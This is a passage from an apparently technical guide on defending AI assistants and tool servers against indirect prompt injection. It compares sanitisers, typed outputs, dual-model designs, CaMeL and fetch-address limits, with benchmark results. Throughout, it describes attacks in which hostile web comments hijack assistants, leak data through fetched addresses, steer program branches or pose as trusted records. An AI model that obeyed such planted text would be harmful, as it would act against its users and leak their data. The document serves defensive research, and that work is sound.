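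A comment that takes over the cleaner can't use it to send an email, because the cleaner has no tools. The comment has to make the cleaner write something that then takes over the assistant, so one text has to work on two models that are doing different jobs. If the cleaner passes the comment on unchanged, the assistant is usually at no greater risk than it would be without a cleaner.

The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash support this reply, because that model was both the assistant and the cleaner. Attacks that used AgentDojo's standard template succeeded 32.5% of the time against the undefended assistant, but only 0.6% of the time when the same model cleaned the text, under either defence. A model is evidently much harder to hijack with an attack written for an assistant when it has been asked to clean a text.

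An attack written to defeat the cleaner may still succeed. Lim and colleagues cite a defence that uses a model to check the text going into and out of each tool. When its designers tested it with an adaptive attack, the attack success rate rose to 30% on AgentDojo's messaging tasks. Kim and colleagues don't claim that their cleaner can handle every future way of disguising an attack, and they advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

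A developer can reduce the risk by limiting what the cleaner may write. The method in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) locates the injected tokens and deletes only those. SONAR, the program Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, removes whole sentences instead. It scores whether sentences support or contradict one another and the user's request, then deletes those that stray from the task, along with related neighbours. The researchers report attack success rates close to zero.

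A cleaner that can only delete text is safer than one that writes freely, because it cannot compose a new message for the attacker. It can still leave the original instruction in place or delete the wrong sentence. Datta and colleagues criticise detectors based on language models because attackers can optimise text against them, and a program that scores sentences might be vulnerable to the same attack.

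The reply answers the objection that a model-based cleaner is pointless, but the protection still depends on how a particular model behaves. A host can replace the assistant's model and keep the cleaner, but if it replaces the cleaner, the host's developer has to measure the attack success rate again, preferably with attacks written for the new cleaner.

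## Returning only the data the task needs

A sanitiser has to separate safe text from harmful text, and it will sometimes make mistakes. Many questions can be answered without this step. For example, if a user asks about a museum's Sunday hours, the server can return only the opening and closing times, and the model can answer without reading any sentences from the museum's page.

The first step Zhang and colleagues recommend is output minimisation, in which the server returns a number, a date, an identifier or a choice from a fixed list instead of the page.

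### Why a strict type is not a filter

A strict type lets through only values of one form, so its developer needs to know only what a proper answer looks like. A field for a time of day rejects a crude command, a polite request and a sentence in an unfamiliar encoding because none of them is a time. A filter's developer has to anticipate attacks, since the filter lets through whatever it doesn't recognise as one.

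In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let four types of data pass from untrusted text to the model that takes actions: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. They argue that an instruction needs free text, which none of these types can hold. A long list of numbers could still spell a sentence, so they also limit the length of lists. By the same reasoning, a single whole number should have an upper limit.

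Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, rank types by how much information they can carry. A true-or-false value ranks below a fixed list, and a fixed list ranks below a string of text. A field with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, which gives a rough idea of the differences:

| Field | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Open on Sunday, true or false | 2 | 1 bit |
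| Time of day, to the minute | 1,440 | About 10.5 bits |
| 200 characters of text, from 95 printable characters | 95<sup>200</sup> | About 1,314 bits |

How the assistant uses a value matters as well as the value's capacity, because even one bit can do harm if the assistant makes a payment whenever the value is true. Costa and colleagues suggest that a model reading the user's emails could choose from a list of actions such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. A hostile email couldn't add an action to the list, but it might lead the model to forward it. A list of facts is therefore safer than a list of actions, and any actions on the list should be safe for a stranger to trigger.

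### A schema for the opening hours

Suppose the museum tool takes a date and returns the hours for that day. Its developer could describe the result in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the permitted form of data:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": { "enum": ["open", "closed", "not_found"] },
    "opens":  { "type": "string",
                "pattern": "^([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]$" },
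    "closes": { "type": "string",
                "pattern": "^([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]$" }
  },
  "required": ["status"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The two times are strings, but the pattern accepts only times from 00:00 to 23:59, written as four digits and a colon. The last setting forbids any field that isn't defined in the schema.

After the server downloads the page, it needs a way to find the hours. If the layout never changes, a simple rule can read them from the right place. Otherwise the developer might use a quarantined model, which reads outside text but has no tools. Either way, ordinary code checks the proposed result before the server returns it. The code also checks that an open museum has two times and closes after it opens, a requirement this schema doesn't express.

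| Proposed result | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Open, 10:00 to 17:00 | Accepts it |
| Open, with a sentence in place of the opening time | Rejects it, because the sentence doesn't fit the pattern |
| Open, 10:00 to 17:00, with an extra field called `message` | Rejects it, because the schema has no such field |
| Open, 17:00 to 10:00 | Rejects it, because the museum would close before it opened |
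| Open, 14:00 to 17:00, taken from a visitor's false comment | Accepts it |

A comment might completely hijack the model that looks for the hours. But unlike a cleaner that writes free text, that model can only choose a status and two times, because the code discards everything else. The protection doesn't depend on how well that model, or the assistant's own model, resists injection.

The server also needs a safe way to report failure. If its error message quoted the rejected value, any injected instructions in that value would still reach the assistant, so the message should say only that the hours were invalid. The `not_found` status is there because a model that must supply an answer may invent one. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing assistants that keep data between requests, takes the same precaution. Its instructions tell the quarantined model to use an explicit failure value, if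 the schema has one, when it can't complete its task.

### Gaps in a typed result

MCP already supports typed results, but a developer can still write a schema that lets arbitrary text through. *Structured output*, part of the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python library, shows a tool that returns the temperature in each of several cities. The library checks that every temperature is a number, but the schema allows any string as a city's name. That is harmless in the example, because the names come from the tool call. If a museum tool listed exhibitions and their prices in the same way, the exhibition names would come from the web page and could contain any text, even though the prices were checked.

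The text copy of the result may also let injected instructions through. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends that servers repeat structured content as text for older hosts. If a developer puts the full page there instead, the host may pass it to the model, and the schema will then offer no protection.

The most tempting way to loosen the schema is to add a field for notes. The museum might close a gallery for repairs or stop admitting visitors at 16:30, and the schema has no field for this information. A `notes` field that accepts any string solves that problem, but it also lets a visitor's comment reach the model again, even though the two time fields are as strict as before.

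A length limit helps somewhat. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that repairs software. One model read the untrusted bug report and could send only short hints to a second model, which made the changes. As the maximum hint length increased from 50 to 200 characters, the agent fixed more bugs, but attacks also succeeded more often. They measured the benefit on only 20 tasks, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

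If the developer can predict the notes, a fixed list is better. The museum tool could return `last_entry_early` or `gallery_closed`, with the time of last admission in a separate field. The list would miss any announcement the developer hadn't thought of, and the assistant would then have to refer the user to the museum's website.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends extracting only specific fields from outside text, such as choices from a list or validated JSON. It says this greatly reduces the risk but does not remove it. Validated JSON can still contain free text, as MCP's weather example showed.

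### Tool Result Parsing

Writing a schema for every tool takes work, and one tool may serve many tasks. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, published in January 2026, describes a defence in which the assistant's model works out what data it needs each time. The researchers observed that tools often return far more than the task requires. An assistant that needs someone's email address, for example, might call a tool that also returns a phone number, a postal address and comments.

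The ParseData method has two steps. When the assistant decides to call a tool, the host prompts the model to list the data to expect, with its format and any logical limits, such as an age between 0 and 120 or a date in the form YYYY-MM-DD. The host also instructs the model to request as little data as possible. When the result arrives, the host gives it to a model with this list and an instruction to extract only the listed values, writing "None" for any it can't find. The assistant then continues with those values instead of the full result.

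For the museum, the list might contain Sunday's opening and closing times. The model writes the list before the page arrives, so a comment on that page can't add an item.

ParseData is less strict than the museum schema. Its published prompts describe the formats in words and rely on the model to apply them, and the model may ask for the type "string". The researchers' claim that injected instructions cannot satisfy the format requirements holds only if the format excludes free text and something enforces it. ParseData aims to minimise output, but it works more like the rewriting cleaners, and its protection depends on the model that does the extraction.

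The researchers added CheckTool for tasks that need a long passage, such as an email the user wants summarised. The host shows the passage to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the passage goes through unchanged. If it does, the host can return an error, or ask the model to delete the words that caused the call and pass on the rest.

CheckTool only looks for text that triggers a tool call, so it would miss a comment that makes the assistant misreport the opening hours without calling a tool. It can also mistake ordinary data for a trigger and delete something the task needs. The researchers found that models with stronger reasoning made this mistake more often.

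### What the tests found

The researchers tested their methods on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with three models and three standard attack templates. The table gives the results for the template that succeeded most often against undefended assistants. "Tool filter" is an existing defence in which a model chooses the necessary tools at the start, and the assistant can't use any others.

| Model | Defence | Benign utility | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
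|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| | Tool filter | 65.0% | 56.9% | 5.7% |
| | ParseData | 54.6% | 54.3% | 4.5% |
| | ParseData and CheckTool | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| | Tool filter | 44.3% | 35.9% | 5.6% |
| | ParseData | 38.1% | 33.4% | 1.7% |
| | ParseData and CheckTool | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
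| | Tool filter | 72.2% | 65.5% | 7.9% |
| | ParseData | 63.9% | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| | ParseData and CheckTool | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

The combination stopped nearly every attack and outperformed two other defences in the study. Repeating the user's request after each tool result left attack success between 12% and 17%, and a trained detector left it between 4% and 6%. The detector also lowered benign utility to below 40% on all three models.

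But the combination made the assistants much worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen3 32B completed 83.5% of them without a defence and 45.4% with both methods. The researchers call utility under attack competitive, which is hard to accept for this model because, under attack, it completed more user tasks without the defences than with them.

ParseData alone looks like a better compromise, at least for Qwen3 32B. When the extracting model could also read the whole conversation, benign utility rose to 72.2%, the same as with the tool filter, and attack success was 1.2% instead of 7.9%. The same change reduced Llama's benign utility from 38.1% to 25.8%. The researchers think the extra text confused the weaker model.

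The paper's average attack success rates are lower than those in the table, partly because the averages count the run without any attack as a zero. All three attacks were fixed templates, and none was written to get past ParseData or CheckTool. The results show that asking for less data can stop many ordinary injections, but not how well a strict type works, because the method doesn't require one.

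Jacob and colleagues did test strict types. They built three agents, each with a quarantined model that read the outside text and returned only typed values:

| Agent | Utility without defence | Utility with typed values | Attack success without defence | Attack success with typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Meeting scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
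| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The zeros are expected, because the attacker's words never reached the model that acted. Utility depended on how well the data types suited the task. Scheduling a meeting requires a time slot from the week's calendar, so returning a list of slots lost almost nothing. Bug reports describe problems in ordinary language, but the typed version gave only a category from a list of about fifty, the likely size of the repair, and the files and lines to examine. The researchers had to test many versions of that schema on a separate set of bugs before choosing one.

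### Summaries, quotations and reviews

A strict type, such as a whole number, can't hold a summary. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for the number of appointments on a certain day and a summary of each description. The count can be returned as a whole number, but the descriptions have to be text, and one of them contains the injection.

Such tasks are common. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 AgentDojo tasks by what an assistant has to learn from outside text. Their percentages imply that 26 tasks needed no model to read the text. In another 51, the assistant could plan its actions without the text, but a model still had to process it, for example to write a summary. In the remaining 20, the next action depended on the text's contents.

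Typed values suit many decisions in that last group. If the user wants a calendar event for any meeting request in three emails, the assistant first needs only a true-or-false answer about whether the emails contain one. If the user wants a summary, the developer has to either let the text reach the acting model or find a way to deliver it to the user without that model reading it.

Quoting a document is harder in one respect, because an accurate quotation must include any injected instruction in the quoted passage, whereas a summary might omit it. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent suggests a partial solution. Its quarantined model gives a file number and the first and last lines of the relevant code, and ordinary code converts the file number back into a name. A document server could likewise return a quotation's start and end positions, and the host could copy that passage directly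 to the user's screen. This works if the user only wants to read the quotation, but some model must read it if the assistant has to discuss its wording.

Reviews can be reduced to numbers, though some information is lost. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The acting model received the median of each score and the number of reviews. Suppose comments from five museum visitors score 8, 7, 9, 8 and 0 for support, and the 0 is there because a hostile visitor manipulated the scoring. The median is still 8, whereas the average is 6.4. A visitor who posted enough fake comments could move the median too.

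The shopping agent lost no utility, but this is weak evidence that two scores can replace reviews. The task was to find products with certain features at a certain price, and GPT-4o had written the reviews, so an agent could probably succeed without learning much from the reviews. A person choosing between two museums may want to know that one has slow lifts and the other has a noisy café. A developer could add scores for lifts and noise, but not for every complaint visitors might make.

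### A valid time can still be wrong

A false time in the right format passes every check, as the last row of the museum's validation table shows, and no schema can prevent this.

When a model can return only a narrow answer, an attacker who manipulates that answer sometimes gains little. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a system in which a model reads each file and decides only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick the model into calling it an invoice, but the attacker could have got the same result by supplying a real invoice.

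Other false values are more serious. The Tool Result Parsing paper gives the example of a user who wants to pay a doctor, but the contact record contains an attacker's email address. The address has the right format and the assistant calls only the tool the user intended, so the paper's defence doesn't stop the payment. The developer has to decide what the assistant may do with a value from a stranger's page, even when its format is correct. An opening time shown with a link to the museum's website needs little more protection, but a payment address should come from a source the user already trusts.

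## Keeping the raw page from the model that can act

Some requests need more from a page than a typed field can hold. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the museum's visitor comments and email the summary to a friend. The host can use one model to read the comments and another to call the email tool.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model, or planner, reads the user's request and calls tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools, and the developer should assume that a page could take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

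For the museum request, the steps would be:

1. The planner reads the request, which includes the friend's email address, and asks the controller to fetch the museum page and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller calls the fetch server, keeps the page in its own memory and tells the planner only that `$VAR1` is ready.
3. The planner asks for a summary of the visitor comments in `$VAR1`.
4. The controller puts the page's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
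5. The planner calls the email tool, giving the friend's address and `$VAR2` as the message.
6. The controller replaces `$VAR2` with the summary and sends the email.

The planner handles two variable names and never receives the visitors' opinions of the museum. A hostile comment might take over the quarantined model completely, but that model can only write text, which goes into `$VAR2`. The comment can't make the assistant send a second email, and it can't change the recipient, because the planner took the address from the user's request.

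The comment can still affect what the friend reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that a message drafted by a quarantined model might contain sensitive data or a new injection for the recipient's assistant. The controller should therefore give the quarantined model only the text it needs. If the prompt also included the user's calendar, the comment could make the model copy the calendar into the summary.

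The controller also exposes the user when it displays the summary on screen. Willison points out that persuasive text could trick someone into copying private data to a website, and that merely displaying an image sends a request to whoever hosts it. He would allow links and images only from an approved list of sites.

### If the planner reads the summary

The user's next message might be "Did anyone complain about the lifts? If so, ask the museum about wheelchair access." The planner can't answer because it never saw the summary. The easy solution is to let it read `$VAR2`, which contains the one-paragraph summary rather than the raw page.

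That puts free text derived from the comments into the same context as the email tool. As with a cleaner that rewrites pages, the comment now has to get past two models, but its success still depends on how those models behave, which the separation was supposed to make irrelevant. Willison calls such output "potentially radioactive" and says it must never reach the planner, even after passing through several models.

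He makes an exception for answers that ordinary code can check. The planner could request a check for complaints about the lifts in the comments in `$VAR1`, and the controller could return the answer if it is exactly "yes" or "no". Like any typed result, the answer might be false, but it can't contain an instruction. The planner can then use the answer to decide whether to write to the museum, without reading the comments.

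Willison described his own proposal as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the planner wastes all the other work.

### One principle and four patterns

Two years later, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues turned the idea into a general principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe for whoever receives it, so an answer containing a link that leaks data would break the rule even if the agent had called no tool.

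The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Their patterns therefore restrict what an agent can do. Four of the six are useful for fetched pages:

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile page can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
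| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each page and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | The answer for its own page |
| Dual model | The planner refers to outside text by variable names | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values that pass through the program |

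Map-reduce suits a question about many pages. If the user wants to know which of 20 museums open on Sunday, the host can start 20 quarantined models, give each a single page and accept only "yes" or "no" as an answer. A malicious comment on one museum's page might put that museum on the list wrongly, but it couldn't change the answers for the other 19. If a single model read all the pages, it might.

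Plan-then-execute is the weakest of the four because the model that fills in the tool calls still reads the outside text. Limiting the model to a few tools gives little protection if an attacker can choose what those tools act on. The paper's example is a file-organising assistant whose plan uses only two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

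All four patterns also make the agent less able to react to what it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent answering questions from a database can no longer judge whether the results were good enough. The museum assistant would have a similar problem if it fetched the page of another museum with the same name, because a planner that sees only `$VAR1` would miss a mistake that a person would notice at once.

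### How CaMeL follows the data

The dual-model design has a weakness when a tool call needs a detail from the page. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email the museum's booking office using the address on its website. The planner has the quarantined model find the address, stores it in a variable and sends the email there. If a visitor's comment includes a false booking address, the email may go to the visitor, even though the planner did everything correctly and the quarantined model called no tools.

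Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system, CaMeL, to deal with it. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs. The program uses a restricted version of Python. For the booking request, it might look like this:

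```python
page = fetch(museum_url)
office = ask_quarantined("Find the booking office's email address",
                         page, EmailStr)
send_email(to=office, subject="Group visit",
           body="Could we book a tour for Sunday?")
```

CaMeL doesn't hand this to an ordinary Python interpreter. It has its own, which works through the program piece by piece and keeps a record for every value of where the value came from and who may read it. The researchers call these records capabilities, and they work as labels that follow the data:

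1. `page` gets a label for outside text, because the fetch tool returned it.
2. `office` gets the same label, because the interpreter can see that it was derived from `page`. The `EmailStr` setting ensures that the value has the form of an email address, but that doesn't change its origin.
3. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. A policy might allow the email if the recipient's address came from the user or the user's contacts, and otherwise require the user's approval.

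The address came from a web page, so CaMeL requires the user's confirmation before sending the email. If the user had typed the address into the request, CaMeL would have sent the email without confirmation, even if the page contained ten hostile comments.

The labels also cover confidentiality. If the program put the user's calendar into the body of the email, the interpreter could check whether the recipient was allowed to read it, without needing a model to classify the text as suspicious or not.

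The design can also improve privacy. The planner needs a capable model because it writes the program, but finding an address on a page is easier, so a smaller quarantined model could do it on the user's own computer. The company hosting the planner would then never receive the contents of the user's emails or documents.

### What the guarantee depends on

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the program, and that a value can't reach a tool if the policy forbids values with its history. This holds even if a page completely controls the quarantined model. Marker tags and model-based cleaners offer no comparable guarantee, because both depend on a model working as intended.

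The guarantee doesn't cover text that a user pastes into their request. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so a paragraph copied from a website can shape the program. The guarantee also depends on someone writing a sensible policy for every tool and keeping it up to date. If the policy for the email tool allowed any recipient, the booking request would go to the visitor as before.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, with and without its policy checks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Practical attacks still worked when they turned the checks off, even though FIDES could hide outside text in variables. Hiding the page from the planner is therefore only part of the defence, and much of the protection comes from checking each action before it runs.

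The software must also keep the labels attached at every step. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports that CaMeL's code sometimes dropped them when the quarantined model extracted a value. It also reports that attacks that planted false data succeeded 23.1% of the time in CaMeL's normal mode and never in its strict mode.

Strict mode also tracks whether a page influenced which actions the program takes. Suppose the user says, "If the museum is closed on Sunday, cancel my train ticket." The program will contain a branch, and a false comment on the page about closing times could decide which way it goes. No text from the page appears in the cancellation, so a system that follows only copied values would not flag it. Strict mode treats the cancellation as influenced by the page, and a policy can then require approval. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026),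 which extends the design to assistants that operate a computer through its screen, calls this kind of attack branch steering. For example, a fake button can make the assistant take a dangerous branch that its own plan allowed.

CaMeL's designers say plainly that they have not solved prompt injection. They worry that policies take work to write, and that users who are asked for approval too often will stop reading the requests. Willison shares this worry but still calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on adding more AI.

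### Security and utility in later tests

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers agree about the security but found a much higher cost in utility than that phrase suggests. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, ran CaMeL with five models in work published in November 2026:

| Model | Benign utility without defence | Benign utility with CaMeL | Attack success without defence | Attack success with CaMeL |
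|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.6% | 32.2% | 44.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 33.9% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7% | 36.7% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.0% | 52.0% | 51.2% | 0.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.1% | 43.5% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

For four of the models, CaMeL roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. The trade-off looks worst for Kimi K2.5, which was already fairly resistant to these attacks. CaMeL stopped the 8% of attacks that still succeeded but reduced the model's utility by more than 46 percentage points. Only Qwen3-Coder completed more of the users' tasks under attack with CaMeL than without it.

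Some of the loss comes from programs that don't run. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small (at most 12 billion parameters). Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against one small model, but average benign utility fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. With eight of the models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, and with Granite 4.2 8B the figure was 68%. CaMeL lets the model try to repair its program up to ten times, which helps explain why CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent.

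These failures left the user safe, because when a model writes a bad program for CaMeL, the task usually doesn't get done. The same study also tested three defences in which the agent's model writes the security rules itself, such as a list of permitted calls. Mistakes in those rules let attacks through, and the three defences allowed 676, 435 and 214 successful attacks.

Better models should write fewer broken programs. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger. But even a better planner has to write the program before the tools return any results, which is the other cause of lost utility.

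*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this difficulty. Each of its 60 tasks forces the agent to change its plan partway through and to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the customer to log in. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main results. Zhang and Lu also recorded zero benign utility for CaMeL with all five models they tested. The attack success rate was zero as well, but this is little evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks.

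The problem rarely shows up in AgentDojo because, by Li and colleagues' count, only six of its 97 tasks need a new plan along the way. AgentDyn is at the other extreme, since all of its tasks do. Its agents also had to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL relies on asking in many doubtful cases. A real assistant would do better than zero on a mixture of errands. CaMeL might work well for a user who mostly wants to look things up and send the results to known contacts, but an assistant that shops on unfamiliar websites would get stuck constantly.

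Some newer designs give up part of the guarantee to recover utility. Zhang and Lu's own method trains a small model to pick out the parts of each tool result that the task needs, and lets the planner rely on them. With GPT-4o, it completed 63.3% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, and 4.4% of attacks succeeded. But when they wrote an attack specifically for this defence, the success rate with GPT-4o mini rose from 3.6% to 12.1%. The method's protection depends on the small model's judgement, much as a model-based cleaner's protection depends on its model.

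CapLite keeps the strict approach but uses fewer tokens, 17,100 per task. Before the agent reads any tool result, the planner must commit to every action that changes something. Ordinary code then refuses an action if the recipient, amount or other decisive detail doesn't appear word for word in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but benign utility was 28.1%, only slightly better than CaMeL's. In the booking example, CapLite would also have to ask the user about the address, because the user had said where to find it but not what it was.

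### What a fetch server can do alone

A developer who controls only the fetch server can build some of this. The server could run its own quarantined model and return nothing but typed values. It could also keep the page in its own storage, return a reference number, and offer another tool that answers yes-or-no questions about the stored page. Most of the other parts belong to the host:

| Part of the design | Can the fetch server supply it alone? |
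|---|---|
| A quarantined model that returns only typed values | Yes |
| A reference number in place of the page | Yes, but only the server's own tools can use it |
| Inserting a hidden summary into an email | No, because the email tool belongs to another server |
| Checking a policy before the email goes out | No, because only the host handles that call |
| Keeping other tools' raw text away from the planner | No, because the server can't see the other tools |

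The server could also have its quarantined model summarise the page, but it would have to return the summary as text. An ordinary host would add that text to the planner's context, and unlike a reference number, the text could carry injected instructions.

The host needs little code to do its part. In Costa and colleagues' version, the host creates a new variable name whenever a tool result arrives, stores the text under that name and adds only the name to the conversation. When the model uses the name in a later tool call, the host inserts the stored text. The host can also restrict the model's output so that the model can refer only to existing variables.

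The separation has to cover every tool that can return outside text. Suppose a developer builds a museum tool that returns only typed hours, but the same assistant also has Fetch for general browsing. If the planner checks the museum's page with Fetch, the visitor's comment enters the context of the model that can send email, and the museum tool does nothing to prevent it. A search tool that quotes a few lines from each page could also let outside text in, as could an error message that repeats part of a document.

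It is safer for the host to put every result into a variable by default and make exceptions for results there is good reason to trust. A host that tracks trust labels can instead let the planner read the page and then require approval for any consequential action. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels this way so that a model that reads outside text can keep its tools.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that such labels quickly become too restrictive, and that keeping the text in variables avoids this by leaving the planner's context clean. The results for FIDES support this. With policies in force, it completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o than a basic planner that read everything, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies switched off, using variables reduced its utility by 6.3%, so hiding text is worthwhile only when the host enforces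 the labels.

### Limiting which address comes next

Some fetch tools don't let the host hide the page from the model. Anthropic's API, the service through which developers use its Claude models, has a web fetch tool like this. Anthropic's systems download the page and insert it into the conversation, so the developer's code can't replace it with a variable first. Anthropic instead limits which addresses the tool may visit.

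Fetching a page can itself be a harmful action, because an address can contain text and the site that receives the request can record it. An assistant that has read private notes and can request any address can therefore leak them without an email tool. Xu and colleagues tested injections that told agents to fetch an attacker's address. Undefended agents did so in 85 of 168 trials, while CaMeL and CapLite blocked every attempt. CapLite requires the user to have stated the address in a fetch, as it does for the recipient of an email.

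Anthropic's rule is looser. As the company's *Web fetch tool* described it in June 2026, Claude could fetch an address only if it had already appeared in a user message, in the result of one of the developer's own tools, or in an earlier search or fetch result. Claude could not fetch an address it had made up itself. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so the tool still applies it even if an injection persuades the model to try to break it.

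In *Claude API*, Willison (2025) judged that the ban on addresses written by the model gives the most protection against common ways of leaking data. He was less happy with the trust placed in user messages, because many applications paste outside text into them. If a host copied the museum page into a user message, an address in a visitor's comment would count as supplied by the user. Anthropic warned that some risk remained. Where leaks were a concern, it suggested turning the tool off, limiting the number of fetches or allowing only known sites.

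Part of that risk came from links inside fetched pages, since whoever writes a page also chooses its links. In July 2026, Willison reported in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Ayush Paul had found a weakness in this part of the rule as it applied to the Claude chat application. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it removed the tool's ability to follow links from fetched pages. In the chat application, the tool can now visit only addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned.

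The API is more permissive. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the documentation as of November 2026, links from earlier fetches still count by default. Developers can now switch off each source of addresses separately. To get close to the stricter rule in the chat application, a developer who also uses the search tool could write:

```json
{
  "type": "web_fetch_20260318",
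  "name": "web_fetch",
  "url_sources": {
    "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" },
    "server_tool_results": {
      "type": "only",
      "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The first setting excludes addresses returned by the developer's own tools. This matters most for a tool that repeats text the model has written, such as one that runs the model's code and returns its output. By default, an address that Claude composed could become approved by passing through such a tool. The other setting accepts addresses from searches but not from fetched pages. Anthropic also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or an access key, unless the user or the developer's instructions supplied it.

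The stricter rule makes browsing clumsier. If the museum lists its prices on a separate page, the assistant can't follow the link and has to search for the page or ask the user for its address. A list of permitted sites avoids this by letting the assistant follow links within those sites. Since August 2026, developers have also been able to set such a list for the agents that Anthropic runs on their behalf (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

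Willison considers the list a much stronger protection, as long as nobody can use any site on it to collect leaked data, which he admits is tricky to confirm. Neither kind of limit stops a hostile comment from reaching the model, so an assistant that can fetch only from the museum's website could still obey the comment and send an email.

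## Outside text that poses as trusted data

A comment can mislead an assistant without giving it any instruction. Suppose the museum's staff reply to visitors in the comment section, and a tool returns each comment as a record with three fields: the account that posted it, that account's role (staff or visitor) and the text. The website's software fills in the first two, and the commenter writes only the text. A user asks the assistant what the staff have said about wheelchair access.

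A visitor might post a comment that includes an imitation of a separate record from a member of staff. If the model takes the imitation for a real record, it will tell the user that the museum said something it never said. The comment contains no instructions to the model, which is still working on the user's question.

Marking, cleaning and withholding all have trouble with outside text that poses as trusted data. Tags around the tool result enclose the real staff replies along with the false one. A filter that looks for commands finds none. A quarantined model might also mistake the false reply for a real one and return a wrong answer that still fits the required format.

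### Mistaking untrusted data for trusted data

Choi, Kim and colleagues named this attack "agent data injection" in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, published in July 2026. Like most researchers, they divide the context into instructions and data, but they also divide the data into trusted and untrusted. Trusted data comes from the tool or the host, such as the sender's address that a mail service attaches to an email. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can write, such as the email's subject and body. "Trusted" here means only that the attacker couldn't have written the data, so trusted data can still be wrong.

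The difference is easier to see in a slightly simplified version of their notation. I stands for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U:

```
Instruction injection:   model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)
Agent data injection:    model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)
```

In instruction injection, the model behaves as if the user or the developer had written the attacker's text, whereas in agent data injection it behaves as if the museum's software had recorded it. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results helps against instruction injection but does little against a false record, because real records also arrive in tool results.

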